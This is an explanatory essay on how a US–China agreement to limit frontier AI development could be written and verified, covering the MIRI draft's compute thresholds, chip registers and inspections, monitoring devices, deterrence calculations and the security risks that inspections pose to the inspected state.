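Demanding full compliance makes most sense when one hidden breach could decide the contest, because small steps then protect nobody. But that is also when the other side is least willing to go first. The two governments could instead require full compliance only for the few obligations that don't work if partly met. For example, a list of large data centres is of little use if it covers half of them, so each country could hand over a complete list on the same day. They could then use matched steps for chips, training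 limits and trade.

| Form | Conditions that favour it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance first | The other side urgently needs the return and has good reason to expect it. | The other side refuses, and its programme grows during the deadlock. |
| Matched steps | Inspectors can check each step quickly, and both sides keep gaining after the last one. | Payments run late, cheating moves to something outside the steps, or AI advances too far between them. |
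| Danger trigger | The governments disagree about the risk today but trust the same test, and dangerous signs appear early. | The signal comes too late, or the country that has to stop disputes it. |
| Joining condition | Only a few states matter, and all of them want a limit. | One named state stays out and leaves everyone free to race. |
| Lapse clause | Each side can spot a breach and resume its own work before the cheat has gained much. | A false alarm ends the deal, or the cheat has already won by the time it lapses. |

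## Writing a limit that can be checked, and checking it

Matched steps, danger triggers and lapse clauses work only if each government can find out whether the other is complying. That depends partly on the treaty's wording. Two honest inspectors can visit the same data centre and disagree about whether it violates a ban on "dangerous AI", but if the treaty bans training runs above a stated number of operations, they at least agree on what to measure.

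The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Claims to check might include the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer ran, and the size and speed of its computing resources. Inspectors should be able to check these claims without exposing trade secrets or weakening the system's security.

Countries might be much more likely to agree on rules that they can reliably verify, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). But drafters who give verifiability too much weight may limit whatever is easiest to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even solid proof that a model took fewer operations than a set limit would not show that the limit prevents the harm its drafters feared.

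### What to limit

| What the agreement limits | How a breach would show | What outsiders cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Many chips running together for days or months | What the chips are computing |
| Chips | A count that doesn't match the register or the sales records | Chips that never entered the records |
| Model capability | A test score above the agreed level | The abilities of a model that nobody has submitted for testing |
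| Research | Unfamiliar methods in training code, or a report from a researcher | Ideas, and experiments that need only a few chips |
| Deployment | A restricted model on public sale | Private use inside a company or an army |

A limit on capability would most directly target what governments fear. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred one in their MIRI draft, but a test may find a dangerous ability only after training, which is also the problem with a danger trigger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that inspectors would have to confirm they had the right model and protect both sides' secrets during the test.

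Training compute is a proxy for capability, and developers can estimate it before a run starts. Chips are even easier to check because they are physical objects with serial numbers, but they are harder to define because no sharp line separates AI chips from other processors. The MIRI draft deals with this problem by adding up the speed of all the chips in a cluster.

Research is the hardest of the five to observe. Scher and colleagues restrict it anyway, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for interviews and intelligence work to be practical. Inspectors of permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily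 and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Inspectors would then not have to monitor research, but they would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved.

Anyone can see when a model is deployed as a public service, but checking a rule on private use requires knowing where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring it closely. This can't work for weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them openly, so the MIRI draft restricts large modifications to such models but not their use. Rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*.

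### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

| Term in the draft | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a training run above it. |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a post-training run above it. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | A run above it needs a report in advance, and approval. |
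| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. |

An H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The draft sets it at 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or are networked to work together.

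Other definitions prevent arguments over what counts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training, count as training. The operation count is the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction.

Before a run above the Monitored Threshold, a government must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each approve the run in writing and confirm that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

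*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same three compute thresholds with a milder procedure. An international agency receives the report, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend that period. Inspectors would have to measure the same things under both versions, but under the first version either government could stop every medium-sized training run in the other country by withholding a signature.

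### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose a country secretly runs 1,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

1. Together the chips complete 1,000 × 4 × 10^14, or 4 × 10^17, operations a second.
2. Reaching the Strict Threshold takes 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17), or 2.5 million, seconds.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 29 days.

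Ten times as many chips, equally well connected, would take about three days. Better algorithms also shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long different clusters would need to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

| Chips | Today's algorithms | After one year of progress | After two years | After four years |
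|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | 22 days |
| 100 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 23 hours | 8 hours | 51 minutes |

The first row shows the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. It is nearly harmless at first, since it would need five years to match a training run at the Strict Threshold. After four years of progress at the historical rate, it could match that run in about three weeks, and lawful owners of small clusters could train models the treaty was meant to prevent.

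A fixed threshold therefore becomes looser every year. After two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little over four years, the threshold would have to be 10^22, below which the draft requires no reports.

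Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either withholds approval, the old threshold returns, and the limit keeps loosening as training becomes more efficient. A drafter could reverse this default by making the threshold fall by an agreed factor each year unless both governments vote to keep it. The governments would have some evidence for that decision, since the technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how much more each operation achieves.

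Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to the same estimate. Another jump of that size would reduce the 29-day run to four days, perhaps with little warning.

However, the threefold rate comes from years in which researchers published freely and computing budgets grew quickly, and progress under an agreement might be slower. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a compute limit removed nine-tenths of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the threshold would loosen as much in 20 years as it otherwise would in two. The research ban in the MIRI draft is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. Until negotiators know whether either measure would work, they can't tell whether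 a threshold will last two years or twenty.

### The measures and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing work a country declares matches what it did, and that the resulting models meet the rules. They also have to confirm that the country did no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. Their paper, which has not had formal peer review, draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts.

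The layers apply to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the MIRI limit. Methods that work well for the projects Baker and colleagues consider might therefore miss a smaller run that still exceeds the limit in the MIRI draft.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
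|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Reports that contradict other evidence | Anything a government leaves out | Long used in arms control, and only proposed for AI chips |
| Chip counts and supply-chain records | Chips that a factory made or sold but nobody registered | Chips with poor records, and the use of any chip | Exists in part, in company records and export controls |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | The work that running chips are doing | Possible at once if governments give access |
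| Devices that record activity | Activity that doesn't fit the declared work | Sites without devices | Small prototypes, not yet secure against a determined state |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of how a developer trained or used a model | Work that nobody declared | Pilot on a single rack of servers |
| Intelligence gathering | Large sites, purchases and communications | Small sites, and often the purpose of large ones | Exists |
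| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know and are willing to tell | Projects with few and loyal staff | Used in other fields, and quick to start |

### Declarations, chip counts and inspections

The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the country must submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, along with any serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and get the technical body's approval for the move.

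A declaration commits a government to specific claims that other evidence can contradict, though it proves little by itself. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty relied on inventories of warships and their tonnage. Under START I, the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons.

Inspectors can compare the register with production records. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors should be able to follow new chips from the factory onwards. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, has to estimate sales from financial reports and analysts' figures because companies often don't publish exact numbers. It estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,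 Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* breaks down the holdings of the largest American companies but treats Chinese customers as one group. Such public data would therefore help China check an American register more than it would help the United States check a Chinese one.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training are letting many small sites work as one large one. Some of the tools for tracking chips may come from trade policy. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checking where exported chips end up would help the United States enforce its export controls now and test methods for a later agreement.

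A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. The method is less intrusive than a visit because it reveals only a general area. But inspectors can't tell whether someone has extracted the key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on such reports.

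Inspectors can begin by counting the chips, comparing them with the register and installing cameras to show that none leave. The MIRI draft adds challenge inspections of suspected sites, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, is a precedent for such access. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off, but they can't tell by looking at running chips whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

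### Recording and re-running the work

Monitoring devices are meant to close that gap. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure power use, and analysts use the readings to estimate how much computing a site has done. Features built into the chips could record the most detail, but a government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or made. Taps and sensors, by contrast, can be added to existing chips, and both governments can examine them beforehand.

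These records allow "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so it could hide such a run if it left slightly under 10% of them unexplained. For a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP, 1% would be enough. At a site with 100,000 chips, the two figures fall to about 1% and 0.1%. A run can also last longer than a month, so unexplained hours can add up across months. The MIRI thresholds would therefore require very complete accounts from the largest data centres, and power readings alone are unlikely to be precise enough.

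A cruder device limits how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Text answers are small enough to pass through the slow connection, so the group can still serve customers. But the updates that chips exchange during distributed training are too large, so the group can't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the connections but wouldn't have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart believe minor changes to existing technology would be enough.

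More elaborate devices will take longer. One proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to save copies of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to make security features inside the chips robust against a capable state that fears getting caught. In 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they wrote that they knew of no significant progress since.

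Re-running declared work tests whether a developer's account is true:

1. The developer records its code, its data and copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. A verifier chooses a part of the run.
3. A separate group of computers repeats that part from the recorded starting point.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next recorded copy.

The same program can give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. The rerun also has to take place on computers that both governments trust not to leak the model or falsify the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

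Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the builders' own accounts of two projects that were working on these problems in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps attached. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which makes Lucid's project the more convincing test. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre, and the announcement gives no results from either.

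### Intelligence and people

Governments already gather intelligence on each other's data centres without permission. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000. To find smaller sites, the host country's authorities would have to help by using sales records, reporting laws and police powers while foreign inspectors observed.

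By the earlier calculation, a site with 10,000 chips needs three days to reach the Strict Threshold, and one with 1,000 chips needs a month. The Decoder's figures imply that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as 500 American homes. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish such a site from an ordinary office or factory. National intelligence can therefore protect against a hidden frontier project better than it can enforce a threshold as low as 10^24.

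The people who install the chips, write the code and pay the electricity bill can reveal what satellites miss. Whistleblowers need a safe channel to the verifiers and protection from retaliation. Interviews help when staff give inconsistent accounts. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective and to work for many different rules. Baker and colleagues are less sure. They say the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and the value of interviews depends on how well those people lie. Both methods would work least well against a small state project with carefully chosen staff.

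### Plan A's 99%

Plan A holds that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

The estimate is based on two observations. Most AI chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and most of the rest should be traceable through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Epoch AI's finding that the largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power gives the estimate some support, although "most" is well short of 99%. Friedman, who doubts that the plan is politically feasible, also accepts that large data centres, advanced chip production and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software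 development.

The percentage depends on which chips count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from an earlier scenario by the same group, counted only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, and also set a minimum for performance relative to chip size. If Plan A uses a similar cut-off, large numbers of weaker chips could be left out without affecting the 99% figure. Nobody can confirm the figure by searching, because a search can't show how many chips it missed.

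Even if the estimate is right, the remainder is large. One per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. Suppose a country owned a tenth of the world's total and hid 1.5% of its share, or 22,500 chips. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in about 31 hours. The hidden stock would also grow for as long as the two governments put off an agreement. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, so the same percentage would amount to about 74,000 chips a year later.

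Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The AI Futures Project cares more about the share, because its Plan A lets both countries keep advancing in monitored data centres, and a hidden project would have to overtake them. The group calculates that an AI trained on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The same amount of hidden computing power could therefore be tolerable under Plan A but disastrous under a halt, because no monitored projects would stay ahead of the hidden one.

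The decade depends heavily on algorithms. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader notes that the fictional company in the earlier scenario used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to produce its most advanced system. The 22,500 chips would need about 140 years to match that with today's algorithms, but less than five if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. These are rough figures from a work of fiction, but they show why Plan A also includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. The reader also asked how the plan accounts for a covert project that develops a completely new design. The reply was that radical improvements that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI, governments that don't trust each other can no longer make such a deal.

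Plan A's preparation time is also open to doubt. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Its author worked on the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so his estimate is not independent. The AI Futures Project expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

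Taps, sensors and bandwidth limits could plausibly be ready in two years if governments start paying for them now, but that timeline is optimistic for anything that has to withstand a state's best engineers. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the devices until several open problems are solved. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that the government and industry set up hardware test sites and coordinate building the first fully verifiable data centre.

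### What inspectors could check now

An agreement that began in 2027 would have to rely mainly on registers, factory records, inspectors, intelligence and staff reports. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about this, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The MIRI draft relies on such access, keeping inspectors where the chips are from the start while verification devices are developed.

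The limit would have to be crude, because inspectors can't yet confirm that a busy cluster of 50,000 chips is doing only permitted kinds of training. They can already confirm that a cluster is switched off, and they could soon confirm that its outside connections are too slow for distributed training. A ban on all training in specified buildings is therefore easier to check than a rule that permits most training and forbids some, though it costs the owners more. Better verification devices would let owners use more of their chips with fewer inspections, so governments and companies that want a permissive limit have the most reason to pay for the research early.

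In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either side has agreed to a limit. The two governments could begin by jointly testing a network tap or a bandwidth limit on a small cluster that holds no secrets.

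## Deciding how much verification is enough

No combination of registers, sensors and inspectors will catch every breach, so negotiators have to decide how good verification must be before they sign. They can judge it by three standards:

- **Deterrence:** a government that considers cheating expects to lose by it.
- **Timely detection:** evidence of a breach arrives while the other side can still respond.
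- **Tolerated risk:** a government that cheats anyway has no more than an agreed chance of success.

Monitoring can be good enough to deter a calculating government and still leave a large chance that a breach would succeed.

### How much monitoring deters a breach

Gan calculates how much monitoring deterrence requires from four payoffs: 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for an advance that nobody answers, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. He measures monitoring by the average number of findings it would produce each month if a country were secretly advancing. He assumes that every finding is true, that both governments see it, and that each country has a response window of 12 months at the start of the pause.

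1. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if no finding arrives within the window. If one does, the other side restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 from the race.
2. If the chance of a timely finding is q, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so breaking out stops paying once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.
3. With m findings a month, the chance that 12 months pass without one is e^(−12m). Bringing that chance down to 68% takes 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month.
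4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month.

Any amount of monitoring between 0.0319 and 0.0556 can therefore support an agreement. In general, the amount m must satisfy ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/k, where T is the payoff from an unanswered breakout, R from a race and C from a joint pause, w is the response window in months, and k is how much each unit of monitoring reduces a country's payoff. Both limits must hold for both countries, so monitoring must be frequent enough to deter the country with the stronger temptation to break out, without outweighing the gain to the country that benefits less from the deal.

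At the lower limit, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring out of a gain of 1.5. A rise of about 74% in the unit cost would make the agreement impossible. If the unit cost doubled to 54, for example, the countries would pay for at most 0.0278 findings a month, which is too few to deter a breach.

The amount of verification needed also depends on how close the rivals are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 0.087 findings a month. The countries would not pay for that at a unit cost of 27, but they would if the unit cost were halved.

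These figures come from payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. Even when the condition holds, monitoring only makes a joint pause possible, because two governments that each expect the other to race will still race.

### When deterrence is not enough

At the lower limit, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, longer than the 12-month window, so a breach would succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring still deters a breach because the 32% chance of ending up in a race cancels out the extra gain from success.

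That reasoning depends on knowing what the rival wants. Suppose the rival values sole control of advanced AI at 8, twice as much as Gan assumes. Deterring it would then take a 50% chance of timely detection, or 0.0578 findings a month. A government with the original values would pay for at most 0.0556, which is not enough to deter this rival. If the government underestimated the rival's ambition and settled for 0.0319, the rival would cheat and probably succeed. Deterrence also fails against a leader who miscalculates, or a laboratory that acts without its government's knowledge.

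A government worried about such cases can set the highest chance of a successful breach it will accept. The table applies Gan's formula to several levels, with a 12-month window.

| Tolerated chance that a breach succeeds | Findings needed a month | Cost to each country at 27 a unit | Highest unit cost both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (deterrence only) | 0.032 | 0.86 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.56 | 26 |
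| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 6.74 | 6.0 |

Each country gains only 1.5 from the deal, which doesn't cover the cost of monitoring even at the 50% level. Monitoring would have to be less than a third as expensive for the gain to cover bringing the chance of success down to 10%.

Combining several measures could achieve the same level of safety. Six independent measures, each with a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, would together miss only about 10% of breaches. This supports Baker and colleagues' advice to use several layers, but the layers are not fully independent, because a small project with loyal staff would defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

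Timely detection also depends on how quickly a government can act on a finding. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear treaty then under negotiation, which treated collecting information as a separate task from judging the importance of cheating and having countermeasures ready in time. Suppose a yearly inspection were certain to uncover any secret project, and restarting development took two months. A project that began just after one inspection could run for 14 months before the other side resumed development, which is two months too long. Inspections every six months would reduce that time to eight months.

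Different obligations can have different verification standards. One training run slightly above a compute threshold is unlikely to decide who leads, so deterrence may be enough. Governments should tolerate much less risk of a hidden cluster large enough to win the race, and they should spend most of the monitoring budget on that risk.

### Access that helps an attacker

Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources spent on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that cost "typically negligible" compared with the costs of arming and conflict. The AI Futures Project estimates that verification hardware would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre, which suggests the same is true for AI. If money were the only obstacle, governments could probably afford much more monitoring than deterrence requires.

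Coe and Vaynman argue that the more important drawback of verification is that it can expose the inspected state to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. In their model, where one state might arm and another monitors it, access has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

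The two states can agree without inspections if outside intelligence reveals enough. Otherwise, they need a level of access that reveals cheating without exposing too much else, and sometimes no such level exists. If exposure were not a problem, a deal would always be possible in the model, however fast a state could arm, because a state that learned of cheating immediately would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This argument is weaker for an AI pause, because a country that has stopped its training runs needs time to restart them.

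To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differed in period, weapons and kind of state. They used documents and histories to establish what officials believed about the temptation to cheat, what they could see from outside, and what inspections would give away.

**Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm this from outside, because Iraq had hidden such work before. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the programmes, but that office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

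Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the exposure problem the 2003 war would have been avoided. That goes too far, since their own evidence shows that Washington was already trying to remove Saddam. They make a stronger case that a government with no hidden weapons can still refuse inspectors.

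Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which could expand quickly by drafting civilians and converting civilian aircraft. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them itself. Its Admiralty warned that they might reveal stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

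In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records and internal discussions for the alternative explanation that the powers chose to limit warships because they considered them offensive weapons. Each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and a senior American official later said that inspections had been no more acceptable to his own side. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the two countries limited the silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves. Satellites were probably only part of the reason for the different result, since, as Coe and Vaynman note, the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union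 with fewer weapons than the United States.

The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987 needed inspections because mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States at first demanded access "anytime, anywhere". Critics within the government called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept that much access to sites in their own country. The final treaty let inspectors monitor the gates of one factory on each side, for only a set number of years. Soviet leaders had also concluded that much of their military's resistance to inspection was meant to hide disorganisation rather than secrets that mattered in war. Mikhail Gorbachev's wider interest in ending the arms race may have mattered as much as the new procedures.

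The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows the cases are important, but not how much of the spending resulted from fear of exposure. The documents are good evidence that officials worried about inspections, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, especially in the Cold War, when the balance of power and the leaders also changed.

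### Data centres with civilian and military users

How many unrelated secrets an inspection exposes depends on the technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which. But nuclear facilities are usually separate from other military and industrial sites, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Shipyards may contain many unrelated secrets, but outsiders can tell a battleship from a cargo ship without entering the shipyard. Governments have managed to limit both nuclear technology and warships.

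States have rarely managed to limit technologies that have many uses and whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. Inspections close enough to settle such questions would have exposed military and commercial secrets. The 1972 convention on biological weapons is an exception, but it has no inspection system.

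Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone". For example, a large data centre might train a new model in one room and process hospital records or intelligence reports in the next. A monitoring device that collects enough information to identify forbidden training might also capture customers' data, a company's algorithms or a military plan.

Inspections would pose different risks to the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be more dangerous for a state that conceals more of its affairs and whose military runs the relevant sites. By that reasoning, inspections would probably threaten China's general security more. The United States would have more to lose from the theft of algorithms, since its companies are ahead. Both would also have to tell a rival where their computing power is. Plan A would let each country destroy the other's computing power if the deal failed,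 so some of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman treat as an obstacle is intentional in that plan.

The problem is smaller for some limits than for AI as a whole. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space missions. Later, the two kinds of rocket diverged and the missiles went into silos, which made them easier to tell apart. Governments could separate AI work similarly by requiring large training clusters to occupy declared buildings that contain nothing else. They would keep intelligence and military work in other buildings, closed to inspectors.

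But closed buildings would be obvious places to cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 Iran deal allowed thorough monitoring of nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. They think a deal can survive such a gap if the remaining monitoring deters cheating. The acceptable size of the gap depends on the limit, since a closed site with 1,000 advanced chips would matter far more under the MIRI draft than under Plan A.

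### Ways to reveal less

Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder if it also improves spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that inspection tools need "demonstrable control", meaning that they collect only the agreed information and the inspected country can confirm this.

The 1987 missile treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which was made in the same factory. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers therefore built an X-ray device to measure the second stage as missiles left the factory, without anyone opening the containers. The Soviet side still complained later that the images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

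Researchers studying nuclear warhead verification have developed the idea further. An information barrier lets the inspector see only the part of a sensitive measurement needed to judge compliance. A zero-knowledge proof can show that two objects match without revealing what either is like. The table shows how similar methods might work in a data centre.

| Check | What else it may reveal | How to reveal less | What remains |
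|---|---|---|---|
| List of sites | Targets for attack or sabotage | Omit details of the buildings | The locations themselves |
| Counting chips | Layout, security and other equipment | Cover unrelated equipment and follow agreed routes | Chips that staff have hidden under the covers |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Little beyond the network's layout | Inspect cables and switches, without reading code | Work that fits inside one group |
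| Recording activity | Customers' data and model design | A sealed device that reports only matches and mismatches | Doubts about the device |
| Repeating part of a training run | Code, training data and model weights | Computers that both sides have examined and that release only the result | The chance of a leak or a false result |
| Interviewing staff | Other projects, and people whom spies might recruit | Agreed questions, with an observer from the host country | Pressure on the witness |

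These methods only partly answer the objection, because they can protect only the information that inspectors don't need, and sometimes inspectors need to know a site's location. Large data centres are visible from space anyway, so listing them reveals less than listing small military sites.

Telling permitted training from forbidden training is harder than telling two missiles apart. Engineers knew in advance how the missiles' second stages differed, and the Soviet Union could not easily redesign a missile to deceive the scanner, whereas a developer can rewrite code in an afternoon. To prove that a monitoring device collects only permitted data, its owner may also have to explain how it works, which could help the other side evade it. Data that looks harmless when both governments approve the device may reveal much more once analysts have better AI.

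An international body could keep what it learns confidential and tell governments only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman say that this would avoid the problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust the body to report honestly and keep out spies. Because the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, a government would have good reason to ask how the body would ensure this.

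Crude limits, such as a rule that certain clusters stay switched off, expose fewer secrets than precise ones because inspectors can check them without seeing what the chips are computing.

### False alarms

A government may also see a breach where there is none. The MIRI draft could allow the largest data centres so few unexplained chip-hours that a bookkeeping error might look like cheating.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model too. They say a modest number would not change the results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number grows, because the other side may punish a government that has complied.

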